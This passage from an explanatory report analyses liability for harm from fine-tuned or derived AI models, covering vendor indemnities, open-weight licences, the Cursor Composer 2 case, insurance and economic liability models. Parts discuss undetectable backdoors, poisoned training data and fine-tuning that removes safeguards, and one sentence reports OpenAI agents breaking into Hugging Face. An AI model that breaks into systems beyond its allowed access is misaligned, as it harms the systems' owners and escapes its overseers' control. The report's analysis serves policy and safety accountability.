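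Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat fine-tuning examples as the customer's content and contain no promise about the safety of the resulting model. Anthropic owes no indemnity for any beta service and limits its liability for it to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less.

#### How the costs would fall

Suppose the supplier paid OpenAI €12,000 over the past year and the patient wins €50,000. If she collects from OpenAI, the 2025 agreement would require the supplier to reimburse OpenAI for the full €50,000 plus legal costs, because her claim relates to the supplier's application.

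If the patient collects compensation from the supplier, the supplier can recover at most €12,000 from OpenAI under the agreement, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. The supplier would first have to show a breach, for example that the service didn't match its documentation. OpenAI could still argue that the compensation was an indirect loss, which the agreement excludes.

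Anthropic's terms seem more favourable to the supplier because it doesn't have to indemnify Anthropic against every claim about its own product, but the indemnity may still cover a patient's claim. The terms count her question as an input, so Anthropic could argue that her claim relates to an input. The supplier could reply that it owes no indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

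Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, but it doesn't bind the patient, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The supplier could ask her to accept its own terms before she uses the assistant, but under the EU's new product liability rules it couldn't rely on them against her, as ActuIA notes.

Customers have less protection against losses that those rules don't cover. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any financial losses it causes, ActuIA reports.

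An indemnity is also limited by what the company that gave it can pay. If the supplier is bankrupt, OpenAI may recover little or nothing, even though its claim is uncapped.

### Open-weight licences

A firm that downloads a model usually gets even less legal protection. The licences of three well-known open-weight models all disclaim warranties and liability, and none offers the firm an indemnity, even for the unmodified model.

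| Licence and model | Must the modifier indemnify the developer? | What must the modifier disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT with one added clause (Kimi K2.5) | No | The copyright and licence notice in any copies, and the Kimi name if the product is large enough |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss-120b) | Only for claims caused by a warranty or other liability that the modifier chooses to offer | The licence and a notice on changed files, if it distributes copies |
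| Llama 3.1 Community License (Llama 3.1 8B) | Yes, for third-party claims over its use or distribution of the model | "Built with Llama", and a name starting with "Llama" for a derivative it distributes |

The Llama licence leaves a small modifier the most exposed. If the patient successfully sued Meta over an assistant built on Llama, the supplier would have to reimburse Meta, and the licence sets no limit on the amount.

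The disclosure duties mainly require modifiers to credit the developer and pass on its terms. None of the three licences requires a modifier to repeat safety tests or publish the results. The MIT and Apache licences require notices only when a firm distributes copies, so a firm that only lets customers use its model over the internet may not have to give them any notice.

### Composer 2 and the missing name

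When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to fix it for the next model (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source*, 2026).

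In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's Sasha Rush later named Kimi K2.5 as the open base model and thanked its developers. The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

#### Did Cursor break the licence?

In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quoted the clause that Moonshot had added to the MIT licence. It requires commercial products, including those built on derivatives, to display the Kimi name prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor was probably above the threshold, since in November 2025 it had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or over $80 million a month.

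But a breach has not been established. According to eWeek, Moonshot said that Cursor used the model under an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. That arrangement may have replaced the public licence or waived the duty to display the name. Moonshot publicly supported Cursor's explanation, and only Moonshot or someone acting for it could normally enforce the licence.

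Cursor may have had a separate duty under EU law. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original training did, which is nine times the European Commission's threshold of one third of that original amount. The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pre-training, which would still put Cursor well above the threshold.

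#### What customers could learn about safety

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 for its coding knowledge, its ability to track a program's state, how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it would run. Cursor then trained it further on code and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3%.

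The body of the report has no similar before-and-after comparison for safety. It describes tests of how the model follows instructions, handles ambiguous requests and responds to interruptions. The only refusals in the results are eight tasks on a public benchmark that OpenAI's safety filters refused across two competing models, and Cursor scored each as zero. Composer 2 may be safe, and Cursor may have tested it privately, but a customer can't use these results to compare its refusals with Kimi's.

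Customers need the name of the base model for security reasons too. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of a model whose developer controls the later training but starts from someone else's weights, in this case those of Kimi K2.5. They don't suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but if researchers found one, a customer who didn't know of the connection would have no reason to check Composer 2.

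Fireworks also handled the weights. During reinforcement learning, Cursor sent it a weight update after every training step, and Fireworks ran the model on the training tasks. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* confirms this role. A record that named only Moonshot and Cursor would omit a company that a security investigator might need to contact.

### What gets lost between model cards

A model card is the description that a developer publishes with a model. Han and Takahashi found no safety notes on some cards, even though they chose mostly well-documented derivatives for their tests. They also observed that organisations increasingly use downloaded derivatives without the original training recipe, which makes it hard to repeat the training and find out what went wrong.

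In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among a much larger set of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that model cards tend to get shorter with each generation and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tend to become more permissive, often violating the original model's terms.

The clinic's supplier can't safely rely on the licence shown beside a derivative, because someone who modifies a model can't grant rights they never received. If someone relabels a Llama derivative as MIT, the supplier may still have to display "Built with Llama" and indemnify Meta. The supplier would need to check the licence of every model in the chain, and may still miss one if someone failed to name the model they started from, as Cursor did at first.

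To test a derivative properly, a buyer would need:

- the exact version of every earlier model, with a digital fingerprint of each file, so that it can obtain the right originals and detect tampering
- the original chat template, to compare with the one it received
- the training settings and a description of the data, including its languages and whether it contained safety examples
- the safety prompts, marking method and saved answers for both the original and the derivative
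- the names of the companies that trained or hosted the weights, and a promise to warn customers about newly discovered defects

Some of this information could reveal trade secrets or patients' messages. A supplier could describe confidential training data without handing it over, or let an outside tester use it under supervision. The name and version of the base model would rarely need to be kept confidential, and disclosing them takes almost no effort.

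A contract can also make an indemnity conditional on testing. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires Azure OpenAI customers to test their own product for output that reproduces other people's content if they want to be covered by the company's copyright indemnity. A developer could offer a safety indemnity on similar terms, with the customer repeating an agreed set of safety tests after each round of fine-tuning. The developer would still have to decide how much change in the model's behaviour it was willing to cover.

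### Can a small modifier insure the risk?

Insurance could pay the patient when the supplier can't, but ordinary business policies may not cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. An insurer that added it to the supplier's policy could refuse to pay for the patient's bleeding stomach. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider AI exclusion for professional and management liability policies.

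Specialist insurance exists, but it may not cover harm from a safeguard lost in fine-tuning. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for some losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If the insurer first assesses the supplier's assistant after fine-tuning, the baseline already reflects the lost caution, and the assistant could give the same dangerous answer for years without its performance falling. The supplier would need cover for the injury itself, or an assessment that includes the original model and questions about medicines.

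The supplier should also compare its policy with the indemnities it has given. General liability policies commonly exclude liability that a business takes on only by contract, with some exceptions. The supplier could therefore be insured if the patient sues it directly, but not if she sues the developer and the developer demands reimbursement. Even a policy that covers both situations has a limit, while the supplier's indemnity to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta is uncapped.

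## Who should bear the cost of harm from a modified model?

The clinic's supplier could owe another company an unlimited indemnity that it can't pay or insure against. Whether the law should allow this depends partly on how liability affects future patients. According to Posner's *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), people who studied the economics of accidents before the 1960s mainly asked how best to compensate victims. Ronald Coase and Guido Calabresi then pointed out that accident law also changes how people behave.

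Calabresi thought accident law should mainly reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. He therefore proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), this idea fits accidents that either party could prevent alone. It fits less well when both need to take care, which is often true of a modified model.

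### A worked example

Suppose a fine-tuned model has a 2% chance of causing €1,000,000 of harm, so the expected harm is €20,000. Re-testing the model would cost the modifier €5,000 and cut the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points, reducing expected harm by €15,000. Hardening the original model would cost the upstream developer €2,000 per derivative and cut the chance by 0.3 points, reducing expected harm by €3,000. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that the two reductions add up.

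| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 2.0% | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Hardening only | €2,000 | 1.7% | €17,000 | €19,000 |
| Re-testing only | €5,000 | 0.5% | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Both | €7,000 | 0.2% | €2,000 | €9,000 |

Both precautions are worth taking. If the modifier has to pay for all the harm, it re-tests the model, but the developer has no reason to harden it, and the total cost is €10,000. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it hardens the model, but the modifier skips the test, and the total cost rises to €19,000. A lawmaker who can make only one of them liable should choose the modifier.

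Splitting every loss in fixed shares can't give both companies a positive reason to act. Let *f* be the developer's share. Hardening saves the developer *f* × €3,000, which exceeds the €2,000 cost only if *f* is above two thirds. Re-testing saves the modifier (1 − *f*) × €15,000, which exceeds the €5,000 cost only if *f* is below two thirds. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that this difficulty is general, because each party pays the full cost of its own care but receives only part of the benefit.

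A rule that depends on what each company did can work better. Suppose the developer pays if it failed to harden the model, and the modifier pays otherwise. The developer will spend €2,000 on hardening to avoid at least €5,000 of expected liability. The modifier is then liable for the remaining harm, so it re-tests, and the total falls to €9,000. But a court has to know which precautions were reasonable and whether the developer took them.

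Courts already make this kind of judgement in negligence cases. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a party must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a strict liability test based on which party could avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Posner objects that Calabresi condemned negligence law without studying how it worked in practice, and cites later research suggesting that negligence law reduces accidents. That research concerned risks such as car crashes, so it offers only indirect support for applying negligence law to modified AI models.

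The result also depends on whether the two precautions catch different failures. Suppose hardening prevents 15% of failures and re-testing catches 75% of those that remain. Doing both leaves a 0.425% chance of harm, compared with 0.5% for re-testing alone. In this case hardening costs €2,000 and saves only €750, so the developer shouldn't do it. Nobody has measured these quantities for a commercial product, but Hossain and colleagues broke hardened models, which is a reason to doubt that hardening adds much.

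### A backdoor that the modifier can't detect

If the danger is a backdoor that re-testing can't reveal, the modifier's €5,000 test doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose the developer can check its training data for €2,000 per derivative, and that this cuts the chance of harm by 0.3 percentage points. The lowest possible total cost is then €19,000, and only the developer can achieve it. If the modifier bears all the liability, the total stays at €20,000, or rises to €25,000 if the modifier also pays for the useless test.

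The number of derivatives also matters, because the developer can run the check once for all of them. A €2 million check costs €2,000 per derivative if there are 1,000, but €20,000 if there are only 100, which is more than the harm it prevents.

A modifier that is liable might still pay more for a model from a careful developer, if it could tell which developers were careful, or decide not to sell the product. Suppose an assistant would earn the modifier €10,000 but has an undetectable backdoor that carries €17,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, the modifier could release it without being liable, because no reasonable precaution would have helped. Under strict liability, the modifier would expect to lose €7,000 and would keep it off the market. Schäfer and Schönenberger consider this reduction in risky activity an important advantage of strict liability.

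### Modifiers that can't pay

Liability gives a company less reason to be careful if it can't afford to pay for the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 claim the same as a $30,000 one.

In the worked example, a modifier with €200,000 would skip the €5,000 re-test, because testing would save it only €3,000 of its own money (1.5% of €200,000). Under strict liability, it needs about €333,000 at stake before the test pays for itself. Under negligence, €250,000 is enough if the developer hasn't hardened the model, because a modifier that tests escapes liability. Shavell proves more generally that negligence keeps some poorer companies careful when strict liability doesn't.

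Compulsory insurance would help pay the victim, but its effect on care depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer could ask for the saved answers from a safety test and charge more if there were none. A fully insured company has no financial reason to take a precaution that its insurer can't observe. Shavell also considers requiring a minimum level of assets, which could keep out companies that are able to pay for their expected harm. In the example, a €1,000,000 requirement would exclude most small modifiers, even those that had cut their expected harm to €2,000.

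Another option is to make a richer company liable as well. Shavell finds that this reduces risk to the extent that the richer company has assets at stake and can control what the poorer one does. A developer that hosts fine-tuning meets both conditions. A developer that publishes weights may have the assets, but it can't control what strangers do with the weights.

Some modifiers will also be impossible to find. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem. Someone who uploads a modified model under a false name has little reason to fear a lawsuit, however rich they are.

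### How a rule for one company can backfire

The developer and the modifier also bargain with each other, so a rule for one can change what the other does. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this in three steps. First the companies agree how to split the revenue, then the developer decides how good to make the general model, and finally a specialist decides how much to improve it for its own field. Some specialists improve the model, others sell it as is, and the rest stay out of the market.

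Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety to the model and let a regulator set minimum levels. In a simple version, revenue equals the product's final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer brings safety to *β*₀, the specialist brings it to *β*₁, and the developer's share of revenue is *δ*, their profits are

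developer: *δβ*₁ − *β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Without regulation, the developer adds *δ*/2 to safety and the specialist adds (1 − *δ*)/2, so final safety is always 0.5. The table shows what happens under different rules if the developer and specialist split revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
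|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If only the specialist has to meet a minimum safety level of 0.40, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach that level to sell anything. The product ends up less safe than it would be without the rule. The developer earns slightly more, while the specialist does all the safety work and earns about a fifth of its former profit. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing in this example, because the developer would earn more by continuing to spend on safety.

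The 0.49 case is the paper's example, except that in the paper the companies can renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the rule. Final safety is still 0.49, but the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

Setting minimum safety standards for both companies can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. Each would benefit if the other invested more in safety, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

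They prove that when costs take this form and both companies receive part of the revenue, at least one minimum for the specialist will backfire. In the model, only minimums below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway can backfire. In nearly 50,000 simulated games where the companies also chose how well the product performed, the researchers again found rules that backfired and rules that helped both sides.

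The proof assumes that the companies know each other's costs, that safer products earn more, and that the specialist can only add safety. The last assumption fits fine-tuning poorly, because fine-tuning often removes safeguards. The models also cover minimum standards, not liability. Still, the worked example has a similar weakness, because a developer that expects the modifier to pay for all the harm has no reason to harden its model.

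### Making the upstream developer pay

The best argument for strict upstream liability is that the developer can sometimes prevent the same harm in thousands of products at once. The developer controls the original training and is often the richest company in the chain. Modifiers cannot remove poisoned data from the original training set.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that customers of large AI services often lack the power to refuse standard contracts for systems they can't inspect. Each company can see only part of the supply chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. They criticised the EU's draft AI Act for making customers who repurposed a system responsible for how someone else had trained it. They argued that those customers couldn't comply and might pretend they had, while the company that trained the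 model escaped responsibility.

When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to find one person to blame. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that this "many hands" problem had already led to arguments for strict liability or for making whole enterprises liable. A patient avoids much of this difficulty if they can sue the developer without proving whose engineer made the mistake.

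But if the developer pays for everything, the modifier has no reason to run the test that prevents most of the harm in the worked example. The developer would also pay for the effects of training data it never saw. It could charge more for medical uses or require customers to test their models, but only if it knew who they were, which it usually wouldn't if it had published the weights.

Proposals made in 2026 differ in how much they would cover. According to Stanciuc, the Socialists and Greens who want a new EU liability law would make AI companies liable for harm from their models, as makers of other products are. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament also see gaps in protection when large companies' experiments cause harm. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,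 suggested a narrower framework, covering companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His framework would do little for a patient injured by an AI medical assistant built on a less capable model.

### Making the modifier pay

Modifier liability is simpler because the victim and the court have one obvious company to deal with, which keeps legal costs down. The modifier also chooses the training data, knows what the product is for and can test the version that people will use. In the worked example, the modifier's test alone would save €10,000, compared with €11,000 for both precautions together.

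Making the modifier pay works badly when the modifier is bankrupt or the harm comes from a backdoor it couldn't detect. Insurance could solve the bankruptcy problem if every modifier had to buy it. It would also pay victims of a backdoor, but the insurer couldn't reward the modifier for preventing harm that the modifier had no way to prevent. A developer that never pays also has less reason to look for poisoned data.

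### Letting the victim collect from either company

Under joint liability with recourse, the victim can collect full compensation from either the original developer or the company that modified the model, and the two companies then divide the cost. The EU's new product liability rules largely adopt this approach. It protects the victim if one company can't pay, and it can give both companies a reason to be careful if their final shares depend on what each did.

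Reed and colleagues propose a standard that could guide those shares. They would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By this standard, the supplier appears more responsible when training on the nurses' messages removes the model's caution. When someone poisoned the upstream training data, the developer appears more responsible, at least based on control and ability to prevent the harm, even if neither company knew about the backdoor.

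The main objection is the cost of finding out what happened. An expert may have to run a fine-tuning experiment to tell whether the modification removed a safeguard or the original model was already defective, and that could cost too much for a €50,000 claim. The companies may not even know who else was involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations in these chains as relatively underdeveloped.

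Indemnities like the supplier's can also undo cost-sharing, even when the developer's own training data caused the harm. Lawmakers could prevent this by barring developers from passing the cost of their own defects on to small customers.

EU data protection law offers a partial precedent. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the EU's Court of Justice looks at who actually influenced the use of personal data, whatever the contract says, and can hold several organisations responsible. But jointly responsible organisations have to agree how to divide their duties, which is difficult if they have never heard of each other.

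Of these three arrangements, joint liability fits the worked example best, provided that recourse between the companies depends on how careful each one was and they can't contract out of it. Joint liability is least fair to a developer that published a sound model, because the developer could have to pay the whole award if a stranger ruined the model and went bankrupt.

### Protecting open-weight releases

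A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from most of the products built on them, and it can't charge more for the risky ones. If it were liable for harm from all of these products, its safest choice might be to stop publishing weights. Other people would then lose models they can study, repair and adapt, and they would find it harder to look for backdoors without the model files.

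Complete protection for developers can seriously hurt victims. If the clinic's supplier is bankrupt and the developer is immune, the patient may recover nothing from either. Immunity would also give the developer less reason to check for poisoned data before release, when it can still fix every copy. Openness might not always improve the market either. Laufer and colleagues cite a model of competing specialists, by Xu and others, in which openness backfires.

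A narrower rule would protect developers from liability for changes others make, but not for defects already in the weights at release. In return, it could require developers to publish their safety prompts, saved answers and a digital fingerprint of each file. A court could then check whether the upstream model had the safeguard and whether someone had altered the files. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to exempt non-commercial projects completely, since a university group may be no more able to pay than the clinic's supplier.

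A public fund could compensate people who can't collect from anyone. Shavell points to funds that some American states set up for people injured by drivers who couldn't pay, including one in New Jersey to which car insurers contribute. A levy on commercial developers and modifiers could help finance a similar fund for AI. The fund would pay the patient even if the modifier had disappeared, but a flat levy would give companies no extra reason to test their models.
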